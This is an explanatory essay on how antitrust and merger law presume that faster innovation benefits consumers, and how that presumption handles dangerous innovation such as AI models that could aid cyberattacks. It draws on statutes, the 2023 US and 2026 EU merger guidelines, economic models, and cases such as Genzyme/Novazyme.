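# Antitrust's Presumption That Faster Innovation Benefits Consumers, and the Problem of Dangerous Innovation

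## What does antitrust law protect, and where does innovation come in?

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what companies may do to escape competition. It covers agreements between rivals, mergers, and the conduct of companies that dominate a market. The officials and judges who apply it look mainly for harm to buyers. Higher prices are the familiar harm, but delays in new and better products also count.

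Suppose two AI laboratories, each building a more capable model, either merge or agree on a pace, and the next model arrives a year later than it would have. An antitrust enforcer will tend to count that year as a loss to buyers, who have to make do with the older model. Someone worried about the new model's dangers may count it as a gain. If the model can break into computer systems, the delay gives the people who run those systems time to repair them. Differential technological development, the principle of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, generalizes this reasoning. The enforcer and the worried observer can agree on every fact about the delay and still disagree about whether it hurt anyone. Antitrust doctrine largely settles that disagreement in advance by presuming that faster innovation benefits consumers.

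### The statutes

The U.S. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so the two laboratories would face it if they stayed separate and agreed on a pace. On paper, a violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for a person.

Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolize a market, and a company can commit that offence alone. Besides size, courts require that the company won or kept its power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A laboratory that pulls ahead because its model is better has not broken section 2.

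Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers. As it stands in the U.S. Code (2024), it forbids one company to buy another where the result "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to move a market toward monopoly. The word "may" lets enforcers act on a forecast. In a merger of AI laboratories, the forecast would concern research that neither company had finished. Federal enforcers have recently brought more cases under section 7 than under any other antitrust provision, according to *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025).

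The European counterparts are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which cover agreements and abuse of a dominant position, and a separate regulation on mergers. The Sherman Act and section 7 do not mention innovation, but the treaty does mention technical development. Article 101's list of forbidden agreements includes those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", though the article exempts some agreements that pass benefits on to consumers. Article 102's examples of abuse include limiting technical development "to the prejudice of consumers". An agreement between laboratories to train models more slowly would fit the wording of Article 101 with almost no interpretation.

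### How courts judge an agreement

The U.S. Supreme Court has long read section 1 of the Sherman Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. Read literally, the section would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract restrains trade a little. A factory that promises its output to one customer, for example, cannot sell it to another. The Court made this point in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Judges have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

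Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without hearing any justification. The rule covers agreements that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). Price fixing between rivals is the standard example. Once the plaintiff proves that the rivals agreed on a price, they cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair or their motive good.

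Most other agreements go to the rule of reason, a fuller inquiry in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market, meaning roughly the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Direct proof would be lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect proof would be market power plus some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
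2. The defendant must then offer a procompetitive rationale, that is, some way in which the agreement improves competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

Lower courts sometimes add a final step, weighing harm against benefit. Courts can also use an abbreviated version of the analysis, the "quick look", when a judge can see an agreement's effect on competition without a long study of the market. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) discussed the quick look in a case about college athletes' pay.

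Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court in *Professional Engineers*, warned that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument for an agreement, only arguments about the agreement's effect on competition. Two laboratories that wanted to defend a slower pace would therefore have trouble at the second step, even if a judge did not apply the per se rule. The concern that a model might be dangerous is a reason for going slower, but on its face it is not a claim that going slower improves competition.

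### From price to innovation

Since the late 1970s, American judges have mostly understood harm to competition as harm to buyers. Under this consumer welfare standard, they judge conduct by how it affects buyers through price, output, quality and innovation. *The Slogans and Goals of Antitrust Law* (Hovenkamp, 2023) points out that the antitrust statutes never mention welfare, and that for most of a century judges described violations in terms of restricted output and raised prices.

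"Consumer welfare" has also had two meanings, which explains much of the disagreement over it. Robert Bork, the legal scholar who did most to popularize the term, counted companies' gains as well as buyers'. He could therefore find that consumer welfare had risen when prices had gone up and output had gone down. Hovenkamp thinks this usage seriously damaged the standard. The narrower meaning, which covers only buyers, is the relevant one here.

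Hovenkamp also observes that courts look at changes in price or output and almost never measure welfare. He proposes that antitrust aim for the largest output that markets can sustain, with output measured by "quantity, quality, or unrestrained innovation". On that definition, the laboratories' lost year is a cut in output, the same kind of injury that prosecutors alleged in a 1906 case when they accused a group of companies of holding down their mills' production.

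The *American Express* case shows how far judges will look beyond price. American Express charged shops higher fees than rival card networks did, and its contracts stopped shops from steering customers toward cheaper cards. The federal government and several states showed that the company had raised those fees between 2005 and 2010, by an average of 0.09% of the purchase price, without spending all of the increase on rewards for cardholders. They lost by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a card network sells a single product, the transaction, to the shop and the cardholder together, so a higher fee on the shop's side proved little. It also saw evidence of healthy competition in the 30% growth in card transactions from 2008 to 2013, and in the premium cards with better rewards that Visa and MasterCard had introduced because of competition from American Express.

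In a passage from *Professional Engineers* quoted in IR Global's *Classic Antitrust Cases*, the Court had already assumed that competition improves "all elements of a bargain", including quality, service and safety. The Court treated safety as a benefit of competition, which leaves little room for the possibility that competition might make buyers less safe.

Innovation joined these other dimensions mostly through guidelines, the documents in which enforcement agencies explain how they read the statutes. In *Competition and Innovation*, a background note for the OECD, García Pabón (2023) found that competition statutes hardly ever list innovation as a factor, while merger guidelines on every inhabited continent do. Innovation concerns were relevant in a third of the mergers that US agencies challenged between 1995 and 2008, according to a study García Pabón cites. These concerns were seldom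 decisive, because enforcers usually raise them alongside a forecast of higher prices, and it is hard to know how many of the cases would have survived on innovation alone.

### Monopoly profit as a reward

The Supreme Court's best-known statement about innovation comes from *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York State, to share its network with competitors. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled. A law firm that bought its service from one of those competitors sued Verizon under section 2 and lost in the Supreme Court.

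Justice Antonin Scalia explains in his opinion why section 2 does not forbid monopoly as such. The chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, attracts talented people to business and encourages "risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth". Courts should therefore leave a monopolist alone unless it has also behaved anticompetitively. Forcing a company to share what it has built may weaken both its own and its rivals' incentive to build. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) describes the result as judicial deference to the monopolist's choices about whom to deal with.

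Scalia cited no evidence for the link between monopoly profit and innovation, and the dispute did not test it, so the passage is better evidence of what judges value than of how innovation works. It also doesn't support rivals who want to slow down together, since a page later Scalia called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust".

### The presumption, stated as three claims

What enforcers and courts take for granted about innovation comes apart into three claims:

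1. Competition usually speeds innovation.
2. Faster innovation usually benefits buyers.
3. The law need not ask which innovations are worth having.

They are easy to run together, but they rest on different kinds of support.

*Antitrust and Innovation* (Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro, 2019) gives the clearest economic argument that competition speeds up innovation. A company that launches a better product takes customers from its rivals, and it has no reason to care about a rival's losses unless the two merge. Suppose laboratory B can spend $7 billion to develop a model that will earn $10 billion, of which $6 billion is profit that laboratory A would otherwise have made. If B is independent, it develops the model and clears $3 billion. If A and B have merged, the $6 billion only moves from one part of the company to another. The model then adds only $4 billion, less than its $7 billion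 cost, so the merged company drops or delays it.

This is mostly compatible with *Trinko*, where the hope of monopoly profit drives invention. Federico and colleagues agree that companies will not take expensive risks without the prospect of large profits. But they argue that a company works hardest when it could either win or lose those profits, so a secure monopolist has less reason to invest than a threatened one. The claim needs the word "usually" because, as they accept, a merger can sometimes speed innovation, for instance by making research more productive. The OECD's competition committee was more cautious, and concluded in 2023 that no single theory explains how competition and innovation relate across industries.

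Legal writing offers much less argument that faster innovation benefits buyers, probably because few people in the field doubt it. García Pabón spends one sentence on the point, saying that innovation lets consumers enjoy new or improved products that suit them better. Federico and colleagues cite research on economic growth that identifies innovation as the main source of rising living standards. That research is strong evidence about innovation in general over long periods, but it does little to show whether buyers gain from getting a particular product a year sooner.

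The claim also covers only buyers. Jonathan Kanter, as head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, complained that the consumer welfare standard overlooks workers and farmers, and he wanted enforcers to protect them too. Workers and farmers at least sell something to the companies in question, whereas a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no dealings with any AI laboratory. Economists call the patient's loss an externality, a gain or loss that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The first step of the rule of reason focuses on consumers in the relevant market, so it has no obvious way to count that loss.

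Antitrust law leaves aside the question of which innovations are worth having, and its legal authority for doing so is *Professional Engineers*. A society of 69,000 engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The trial judge banned the rule without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court approved. Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had already settled whether competition serves the public interest, subject to any exceptions it makes by statute. *Competition, Consumer Welfare & The Sherman Act* (Werden 2008) collects similar statements by the Court. Stevens also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because so many ordinary things, from cars to drugs, can hurt people that an exception "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

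The engineers' case concerned prices, so applying it to the pace of invention takes a further step. Economists who write about innovation seem to take that step without much discussion. Federico and colleagues call competition policy "agnostic" about the type of innovation involved, although they are thinking of start-ups and established companies rather than safe and unsafe products. In García Pabón's account of enforcers' mistakes, too much enforcement can discourage companies from inventing, and too little can leave markets so concentrated that companies stop trying to invent. Both mistakes lead to too little innovation, and the account doesn't include mistakes that bring a harmful product to market sooner.

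Antitrust law does not require a company to hurry. Stevens noted that an engineer who independently decides not to discuss price until the job is clear does nothing unlawful. By the same logic, a laboratory can ordinarily hold back its own model for as long as it likes. The Court's position was that Congress should deal with dangerous products, and that companies may not do so by agreeing among themselves to compete less. It did not hold that such products are good for people.

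If the two laboratories have evidence that their merger would bring the next model sooner, they can use it to contest the claim that competition speeds innovation, and an enforcer would have to take it seriously. Evidence that the model should come later is far less useful to them, because the law has a rule about who gets to decide when it is released, and stronger evidence of danger does not change that rule.

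## How do merger guidelines treat slower innovation as a harm?

Companies planning a difficult merger consult competition agencies' merger guidelines to learn what officials will count as harm. The guidelines have counted slower innovation as a harm for about thirty years, and the newest European ones discuss it at much greater length than their predecessors did. Agencies approve most mergers. EU officials cleared more than 99% of the deals they decided over the last ten years, about 95% of those without conditions, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026).

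### The American guidelines

Antitrust authorities traditionally review a merger by starting with a market and counting the sellers the deal would leave in it. This method doesn't work when two companies are developing something nobody sells yet, because there is no price to raise and no market shares to add up.

Richard Gilbert and Steven Sunshine, who had both served in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, proposed a way around the problem in a 1995 article. They treated research as a market in which companies compete, which they called an innovation market. Officials reviewing a merger would identify where the companies' research overlapped, look for others able to do similar work, and ask whether the merged company would have reason to do less research.

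The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share merger enforcement, adopted the term that same year in section 3.2.3 of their guidelines on licensing intellectual property. They defined an innovation market as the research and development aimed at particular new or improved goods or processes, plus close substitutes for that research and development. They would apply the concept only when the research needed specialized assets that particular companies held, since otherwise almost anyone might count as a competitor. They also said they would ordinarily not challenge a licensing arrangement if at least four other independent companies could do comparable research.

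An innovation market measures research effort, meaning who is doing research and how much. The definition's only reference to the value of the results is its description of the goods as "new or improved", and calling goods "improved" assumes that the change is for the better.

The same two agencies covered mergers between competitors in their 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines. Section 6.4, "Innovation and Product Variety", contains two theories of harm, or explanations of how a merger would hurt competition. As García Pabón summarizes them, the merged company may have less incentive to continue developing a product or to start developing new ones. The first concern is greatest when one company's project would take substantial sales from the other. The second is harder to prove because officials have no project to point to and must argue from the companies' capabilities. Section 6.4 also allows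 for the argument that the two companies have complementary skills and would invent more together.

In July 2023 the agencies proposed a replacement in which they called innovation a "critically important dimension of competition". They said they might define a market around products that did not yet exist, and that competition matters more to innovation when the merging companies are among the few with the necessary staff, facilities or research projects. Two leading AI laboratories would fit that description well. García Pabón still groups the proposal with the more traditional approaches, because the agencies assume that competition drives innovation and pay less attention to how innovation can reshape a market.

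The agencies issued the final guidelines in December 2023 and covered innovation in section 4.2.E. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that the guidelines remained in effect. They do not bind judges, and the agencies can replace them without congressional approval.

Other countries' guidelines are similar. Under guidelines that García Pabón describes as among the most detailed, Chile's competition agency considers whether a merger will eliminate one of two similar projects and so affect how fast products reach the market.

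### The European guidelines of 2026

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, as Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, küresel rekabette daha güçlü şirketler için birleşme kriterlerini yeniledi* reports. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). The Commission will now give more weight to long-term gains from innovation and investment, but it keeps its power to block harmful mergers, according to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026).

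The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published on 30 April 2026, is the fullest official account anywhere of how a merger can harm innovation. The European Commission (2026) presented it as its first comprehensive framework for the subject. The adopted guidelines may differ in detail from the draft. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), the Commission said that it might apply the draft's approaches in suitable cases before adopting a final text.

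In the key passage, paragraph 175, the Commission writes that it will ask whether the merger significantly impedes innovation rivalry, rather than focus on a specific future outcome, which may be uncertain. It describes this rivalry as a process that "has the potential to generate innovation and therefore has competitive value in the present". This approach is practical, since nobody can describe an invention that does not exist. But a test that does not require officials to know what the research will produce gives them no way to judge whether the product would be good for anyone. The Commission instead infers that the process is valuable from its potential to generate innovation.

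The Commission then describes several forms of harm.

**Dropped or delayed projects (paragraphs 180 to 185).** When two companies have overlapping research projects, or one has a project that threatens the other's existing product, the merged company may discontinue, delay or redirect one of them. Officials look at how closely the projects compete, how many similar projects other companies have under way, the merging companies' post-merger plans, and whether either company suppressed innovation after an earlier deal. A "project" need not be far advanced, and in fast-moving markets it can be a plan that could quickly materialize. That definition fits AI development better than it fits drug development, with its long, staged trials.

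Because the guidelines include the word "redirect", a merged AI laboratory's decision to move researchers from building a more capable model to making the existing one safer could count as harm. The companies could answer under paragraph 175 that the merger had freed resources for other promising research, but that research must be relevant to the market or customers in question. Safety work would probably qualify if customers wanted it, but would have a weaker claim if it mainly protected people other than customers.

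Paragraphs 186 to 191 address the risk that a merger slows innovation across an industry. Officials compare whole research organizations and do not need to identify a matching pair of projects. If only a few companies can do a certain kind of research, a merger of two of them removes the competitive pressure between them and reduces the pressure on the rest. Buyers may then be less likely to benefit from new or improved products. The evidence includes research budgets, the size and experience of research teams, patents, and documents showing that one company reacted to the other's work. The Commission also looks for an "important innovative force", a company with more influence on innovation than its size suggests. One sign of such a company is "the fast pace and significance of its past innovations", so a laboratory's record of fast innovation strengthens the case against letting a rival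 buy it.

**Lost investment rivalry (paragraphs 169 to 174).** Companies also compete by building networks, factories and other capacity, and a merger may lead them to cancel, shrink, delay or redirect those investments. Two AI laboratories that had each planned a large data center might build only one after merging. Even if the merged company intends to carry out every existing plan, the Commission can object that the company will have less reason to invest later.

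The Commission also offers companies some reassurance, in the form of an "innovation shield" (paragraph 192). It covers mergers that involve a small innovative company or a research project with competitive potential. The Commission will in principle find no harm, under any theory, if the deal meets conditions that depend on where the companies overlap:

- If the companies do not overlap at all, and do not work in closely related markets or fields of research, the shield applies.
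- If one company's project overlaps with the other's existing business, their market share must be no more than 40%, and at least three other companies must have independent projects of similar potential.
- If two projects overlap, at least three other companies must have independent projects of similar potential.
- If the companies' research capabilities overlap, their combined share must be no more than 25%, both in the field of research and in the industry's research as a whole.
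- If one company's project would enter a market related to the other's business, such as a supplier's or a customer's, their share of that related market must be no more than 40%.

An established company buying a start-up may exceed either of the 40% limits, or fall short of the three other projects required alongside the first, as long as it is not the market's largest company or a "gatekeeper", the EU's term for certain very large digital platforms.

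Suppose five laboratories of equal size are developing comparable models, and two of them want to merge. Three other independent projects would remain, which satisfies the condition on overlapping projects. But the merged laboratory would have 40% of the field's research, well over the 25% limit on overlapping capabilities, so the merger would probably not be shielded from ordinary review. All of the conditions concern market position and the number of rivals, so a start-up designing a vaccine would get the same protection as one designing software that breaks into hospital computers if their figures matched.

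### The economics behind the guidelines

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave the classic argument that competition encourages invention. Suppose a new process would bring its owner a profit of 100. A company that currently earns nothing gains the whole 100 by inventing it, while a monopolist already earning 70 gains only 30, because most of the new profit replaces the old. Federico and colleagues accept the underlying idea but warn that Arrow's model does not fit real mergers, because it allows for only one possible inventor and assumes that competing companies make no profit before the invention.

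Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1940s, saw large companies as the main innovators. Federico and colleagues agree that the biggest companies in many fast-changing industries invent a great deal, since developing the next generation of a product can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But companies also grow large by innovating, so their size may be as much a result of innovation as a cause of it. Merging companies can use Schumpeter's reasoning to argue to officials that higher prices after the merger would make innovation more rewarding. The Commission accepts in paragraph 177 that this can happen, but thinks it unlikely to make up for the harm to consumers.

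Modern merger analysis relies mainly on what economists call business stealing, the effect behind the earlier example of laboratories A and B. The effect is larger when the two products are close substitutes and when the rival makes a high profit on each sale. High margins are common in industries that spend heavily on research, because companies need them to recover the cost. A merger is therefore especially likely to weaken the incentive to innovate in these industries, where innovation matters most.

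In economic models of patent races, companies compete to invent something first. Federico and colleagues report that competition typically makes the invention arrive sooner in these models, because each company ignores the losses its success would impose on the others. The earlier arrival therefore doesn't prove that the timing is best for everyone.

In a well-known study of British companies' patents from 1973 to 1994, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found an inverted U, with innovation highest at middling levels of competition and lower at both extremes. They argued that competition pushes evenly matched companies to invent to get ahead of each other, but very strong competition discourages companies that have fallen behind, because catching up would earn them little.

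If the inverted U held for mergers, a deal in a fiercely competitive industry might speed innovation. Federico and colleagues, who hold that a threatened company invests more than a secure one, reject applying the curve to mergers and call the literature on competition and innovation "misleading" in a section heading. The curve also gives officials little help in predicting the effect of a merger, because Aghion's team measured competition by profit margins across whole industries, while a merger removes one particular rival.

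In 2018, Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo raised a more specific objection to a model by Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti in which a merger reduced innovation. That result depended on the merged company continuing to divide its research evenly between two laboratories. Denicolò and Polo showed that the company might do better to concentrate its research in one, and that avoiding duplicated work could make it more likely to succeed.

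Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro accept that some mergers make research more productive, but they treat any such gain as an offset to the lost rivalry. They still start from the view that a merger between rival innovators tends to reduce innovation. They also value competition for producing a greater variety of approaches, which a company running one laboratory would find hard to match. In paragraph 175, the Commission similarly required the companies to produce evidence that they would put the freed resources to good use. Denicolò and Polo argue persuasively that a harmful effect is not inevitable, but their argument is less useful to two laboratories that cannot show in detail what they would do with the money saved.

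Some critics doubt that officials can make these forecasts. The International Center for Law & Economics told the European Commission that many of the draft's theories depend on debatable predictions about distant and uncertain markets, and asked for less ambitious guidelines with clearer rules. The Commission has been looking for better evidence, and in September 2026 it published a study by Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs that linked merging companies and their rivals to patent and financial records to measure how reviewed mergers had affected innovation and profit margins. Such records can help show whether a merger slowed invention, but they are little help in judging whether the missing inventions would have done people good.

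### Where the positive sign comes from

Laboratory A is considering a new model that would cost 80 and earn 100, of which 40 is profit that would otherwise go to laboratory B. If the laboratories are separate, A would make 20 and so funds the project. If they have merged, the 40 is no longer a gain, because the merged company would have earned it anyway. The project then adds only 60 for a cost of 80, so the company drops it.

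The model would have been worth 150 more to buyers than they would have paid for it, and they lose that surplus when the company drops the project. Under any of the guidelines described above, an official would have a clear theory of harm.

Suppose the model would also make cyberattacks easier, causing an expected 200 in harm to hospital patients and other people who have no dealings with either laboratory. The table shows what each party would count when judging whether the project should go ahead.

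| Effect of going ahead | Laboratory A alone | Merged company | Merger official | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's earnings | +100 | +100 | – | +100 |
| Project's cost | −80 | −80 | – | −80 |
| Laboratory B's lost profit | – | −40 | – | −40 |
| Buyers' surplus | – | – | +150 | +150 |
| Harm to third parties | – | – | – | −200 |
| **Total** | **+20** | **−20** | **+150** | **−70** |

If the merged company drops the project, society is better off by 70, but the official counts a loss of 150. The official would count the same loss if the harm to third parties were 2,000.

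Innovation counts as a benefit here because the official's column has only one entry, the product's value to its buyers. That value is normally positive, because people rarely pay for a product that they expect to leave them worse off. Dropping a project that buyers want can therefore only count as a loss. In practice the official would probably not estimate the 150 either, because paragraph 175 of the European draft requires only that the merger significantly impede a process that might have produced the model.

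This shortcut does no damage for many products. The project would be worth 130 to society if it did not harm third parties, so the official's objection is sound as long as that harm is below 130. The guidelines lead to the wrong answer when the harm exceeds 130, and they do not require anyone to check whether it does.

Officials have a good reason to leave out laboratory B's loss of 40. B loses customers because A has offered them something better, which is how competition is supposed to work. Federico and colleagues call this a "pecuniary" externality, an effect that reaches B through the market. The patients, by contrast, suffer a real harm that isn't offset by a better deal for any customer. After a merger, A would take B's loss into account but would still ignore the patients' loss.

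The European draft offers no obvious way to take the patients into account. The Commission defines consumers broadly, including business customers and people who buy indirectly, but only if the loss of competition may affect them. It also wants mergers to support "resilience", which covers the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But where it connects resilience with innovation rivalry, it worries that weaker rivalry will make customers less resilient. National governments can intervene to protect legitimate interests other than competition, but only by blocking a merger or attaching conditions to it, so they could not rescue a merger that the Commission had prohibited. The laboratories might still try to present the avoided harm as a benefit of their merger, but that benefit would have to pass separate tests for efficiencies.

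Mergers are still a poor way to stop dangerous projects. The merged company drops the model because it would take sales from laboratory B, not because it is dangerous. If A had already spent 50 of the 80 before the merger, finishing the project would cost only 30 and add 60, so the company would finish it however dangerous it was. The Commission notes in paragraph 184 that early projects are tempting to cancel because more of the spending is still avoidable. Mergers are therefore most likely to stop projects early, when people know least about their dangers.

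The merged company and the official would treat a protective technology the same way. Suppose A's project were a tool for repairing hospital software, with the same cost, earnings and surplus for buyers, but a benefit of 200 to third parties. Society would gain 330 from the tool, but the merged company would still drop it, and the official would again record a loss of 150.

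## What have agencies and courts decided about mergers that threatened innovation?

Agencies often allege that a merger will harm innovation, but they seldom have to prove it. Gilbert (2008), in *Innovation Markets after Genzyme/Novazyme*, found that the FTC made this allegation in 57 of its 63 merger challenges in research-heavy industries between 1996 and mid-2008. By then, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had challenged a proposed merger on innovation grounds alone. Companies usually agree to sell part of the business or abandon the deal, so most of what is known about these cases comes from complaints, press releases and officials' statements.

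### Transmissions for buses and garbage trucks

In November 1993 the US Justice Department sued to stop General Motors (GM) from selling Allison, its transmission division, to the German company ZF Friedrichshafen. Allison and ZF both made automatic transmissions for heavy vehicles. The merged company would have had 78% of the American market for bus transmissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sues GM Over Unit's Sale to German Rival* (1993).

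Outside a few such products, ZF sold little in the United States, so the department could not base its whole case on a forecast of higher American prices. Gilbert (2020), who was the department's senior antitrust economist at the time, recalls in *Innovation Matters* that its staff also worried about losing the strong competition between Allison and ZF in Europe. That competition gave both companies a reason to develop better transmissions, which American buyers would also get. The department therefore alleged harm to a worldwide innovation market, two years before the term appeared in its guidelines.

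Steven Sunshine, then a deputy head of the Antitrust Division, described the evidence in a speech, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Initiatives In Merger And Joint Venture Analysis* (1994). Investigators had found that the companies competed directly in innovation and that the merged company would have controlled most of the world's assets needed for that work. This is good evidence of rivalry, though it doesn't show how much the merger would have delayed a better transmission.

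GM and ZF abandoned the deal, so no judge ruled on the theory. Rapp, in *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis*, pointed out that the department already had enough ordinary grounds to object, such as high market shares. He thought the new approach had little basis, because economists had found no reliable link between the number of companies doing research and the amount of innovation. Gilbert still thinks the challenge protected innovation, but he relies on later economic research rather than a comparison of what Allison and ZF later built.

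Nobody involved seems to have wanted better transmissions to come later. Some critics disliked a foreign company acquiring Allison's technology because Allison had defense contracts. This was the closest anyone came to a concern about people outside the market, but it was about who would control the technology rather than when it would be developed.

Sunshine said the department might allow a merger that created market power if the companies could clearly show that the merger was necessary to bring important innovation to market more quickly. He mentioned no exception for a merger that would benefit the public by slowing innovation. The 1995 article in which he and Gilbert proposed innovation markets helps explain why. In a passage that Rapp quotes, they infer from buyers' choices that more product innovation makes consumers better off, as long as other products do not become scarcer or more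 expensive. That condition does not account for injuries to people who don't buy the products.

### Two programs for one fatal disease

The FTC's investigation of Genzyme and Novazyme comes closest to testing the presumption in favor of speed on its own, because price played almost no part in it. The investigation concerned treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder in which patients lack an enzyme. Without it, a stored sugar called glycogen builds up in their cells and destroys muscle. Many patients are infants and children, and in 2001 there was no effective treatment.

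Only Genzyme and Novazyme were still making real progress on replacing the enzyme. Genzyme was a large biotechnology company with an early program, and Novazyme had about 80 employees and some promising results in mice. Genzyme bought Novazyme in September 2001 for about $120 million. The deal was too small to require advance reporting, so the FTC examined it only after it closed.

The Orphan Drug Act, a US law on drugs for rare diseases, shaped the companies' incentives. The first Pompe treatment approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have the market to itself for seven years, and a second could enter during that time only if it was shown to be superior.

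In January 2004 the FTC closed the investigation by three votes to one, with one commissioner not taking part. Muris (2004) set out his reasons for closing it in *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris*. He began with the patients, for whom "the paramount goal is the earliest possible introduction of an effective treatment", since a gain of even a few months would save lives.

Muris then asked whether the merger had ended a race. By his definition, two companies are racing only if at least one believes that changing its research spending would significantly change its chance of finishing first. He found no evidence that either company believed this. Genzyme expected its enzyme to be ready sooner, and Novazyme was attractive because its enzyme might work better. Each had good reason to hurry regardless of what the other did.

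The remaining concern was that Genzyme would delay the second drug. If Genzyme's own enzyme succeeded, a better one from Novazyme would take sales from it. Genzyme might also hold the better drug back until the first seven years of protection ran out, and so get fourteen years in all. Muris took this concern seriously but thought the merger agreement made delay less likely. Genzyme had promised Novazyme's former shareholders $87.5 million if two products using its technology won approval by set dates. It had also put Novazyme's chief executive, John Crowley, in charge of the whole Pompe program, and two of Crowley's children had the disease.

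Finally, Muris considered how the merger would affect patients if Genzyme's own program failed and if it succeeded. He put the chance of failure at about 25%. Patients would then depend mainly on Novazyme's drug, and he believed the merger had sped up its development by letting scientists compare the competing enzymes and avoid dead ends. If Genzyme's program succeeded, the merger might delay Novazyme's drug, though he called that a "bare theoretical possibility".

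Muris also estimated that Novazyme's program had about a 20% chance of success at the time of the merger. If the two programs' results were independent, there was only about a 5% chance that Genzyme's drug would fail and Novazyme's would work, the case in which the merger would do the most good. There was a 15% chance that both would work, the case in which it might do harm. Muris's conclusion can still hold despite these odds, because a first treatment for a fatal disease is worth far more than a second and because he thought deliberate delay unlikely, but it depends heavily on those two judgments.

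Thompson (2004), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, disagreed with nearly every step except the first. He considered the deal a merger to monopoly and thought the FTC should presume it harmful unless Genzyme proved otherwise. In his view, the two companies had been racing, and Genzyme had wanted as long a lead as possible because patients doing well on one treatment would hesitate to switch. The merger let Genzyme decide alone whether to postpone either project.

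Thompson's most striking evidence was the delay in Novazyme's program. Before the deal, Novazyme had expected to begin human trials by the end of 2001. Genzyme later forecast that Novazyme's product would go on sale in 2005, then pushed this back to between 2009 and 2011. Muris blamed early optimism and unexpected scientific problems. Thompson accepted that the evidence could not show whether Genzyme had slowed the research, but he did not think that settled the matter. A company under investigation controls its own behavior, and nobody can observe how fast an independent Novazyme would have moved.

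Thompson also saw Muris's reassurances as reasons for concern, because Genzyme could save the $87.5 million by being late and Crowley had left after about a year.

Commissioner Harbour did not vote, but she explained her views in *Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*. She favored a presumption of harm when a merger eliminates all competition in an innovation market, and she thought the delays amounted to "an unequivocal slowdown". She also valued having separate teams try different approaches, regardless of which team finished first.

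Gilbert tried to settle the argument about incentives by asking what would happen if Genzyme's drug arrived first and Novazyme's better one followed. The answer depended on what regulators and customers would do. Suppose both drugs succeed, and the first is worth 100 in profit and the second 120.

| What happens to the second drug | Profit to an independent Novazyme | Extra profit to the merged company | Merger's effect on the second drug |
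|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces the first and earns only its added value | 20 | 20 | None |
| It shares the market equally with the first | 60 | 20 | Slower |
| The FDA keeps it out during the seven years | 0 | 20 | Faster |

In the last case, the merged company would also have less reason to invest in the first drug, so even then the overall effect is uncertain. Gilbert concluded that neither side's starting presumption was safe. In a footnote, he set aside the question of whether the companies' incentives matched the social value of the research. None of the commissioners had raised that question either, though Muris came close when he said that moving research money between deadly diseases raises "very difficult issues".

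None of the three statements discusses whether the drug might arrive too soon, and there was little apparent reason to. Patients were dying without the drug, it posed no obvious danger to anyone else, and the FDA would decide whether it was safe enough to sell. Muris even cited delay as a reason not to sue, because Novazyme's chief scientist would have had to leave his laboratory to testify.

In April 2006 Genzyme (2006) announced the approval of Myozyme, the first treatment for Pompe disease. This fits Muris's expectation that Genzyme's program would deliver the first drug, but it is little evidence of whether the merger delayed a better one.

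The FTC dealt with Pompe disease again in December 2023, when it sued to stop Sanofi, which by then owned Genzyme, from licensing an experimental Pompe pill from Maze Therapeutics. Sanofi dropped the deal. In *Non-Price Effects in Mergers*, Sayyed (2024) lists the complaint among those in which the FTC alleged an innovation race, and warns that the facts do not always support such claims.

### How often do companies buy rivals to close them down?

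Research projects fail for many reasons, so a single deal can't show whether Thompson's suspicion was reasonable. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for a pattern across the pharmaceutical industry by following more than 16,000 drug projects begun by more than 4,000 companies and recording which changed owners and which continued.

The study mainly compared acquired projects that overlapped with a drug the buyer already had, meaning that they treated the same kind of condition in the same way, with acquired projects that did not. Takeovers disrupt research, and buyers sometimes discover that a project they bought is unpromising, but those problems should affect both groups. Overlapping projects were about 23% less likely to continue than the others.

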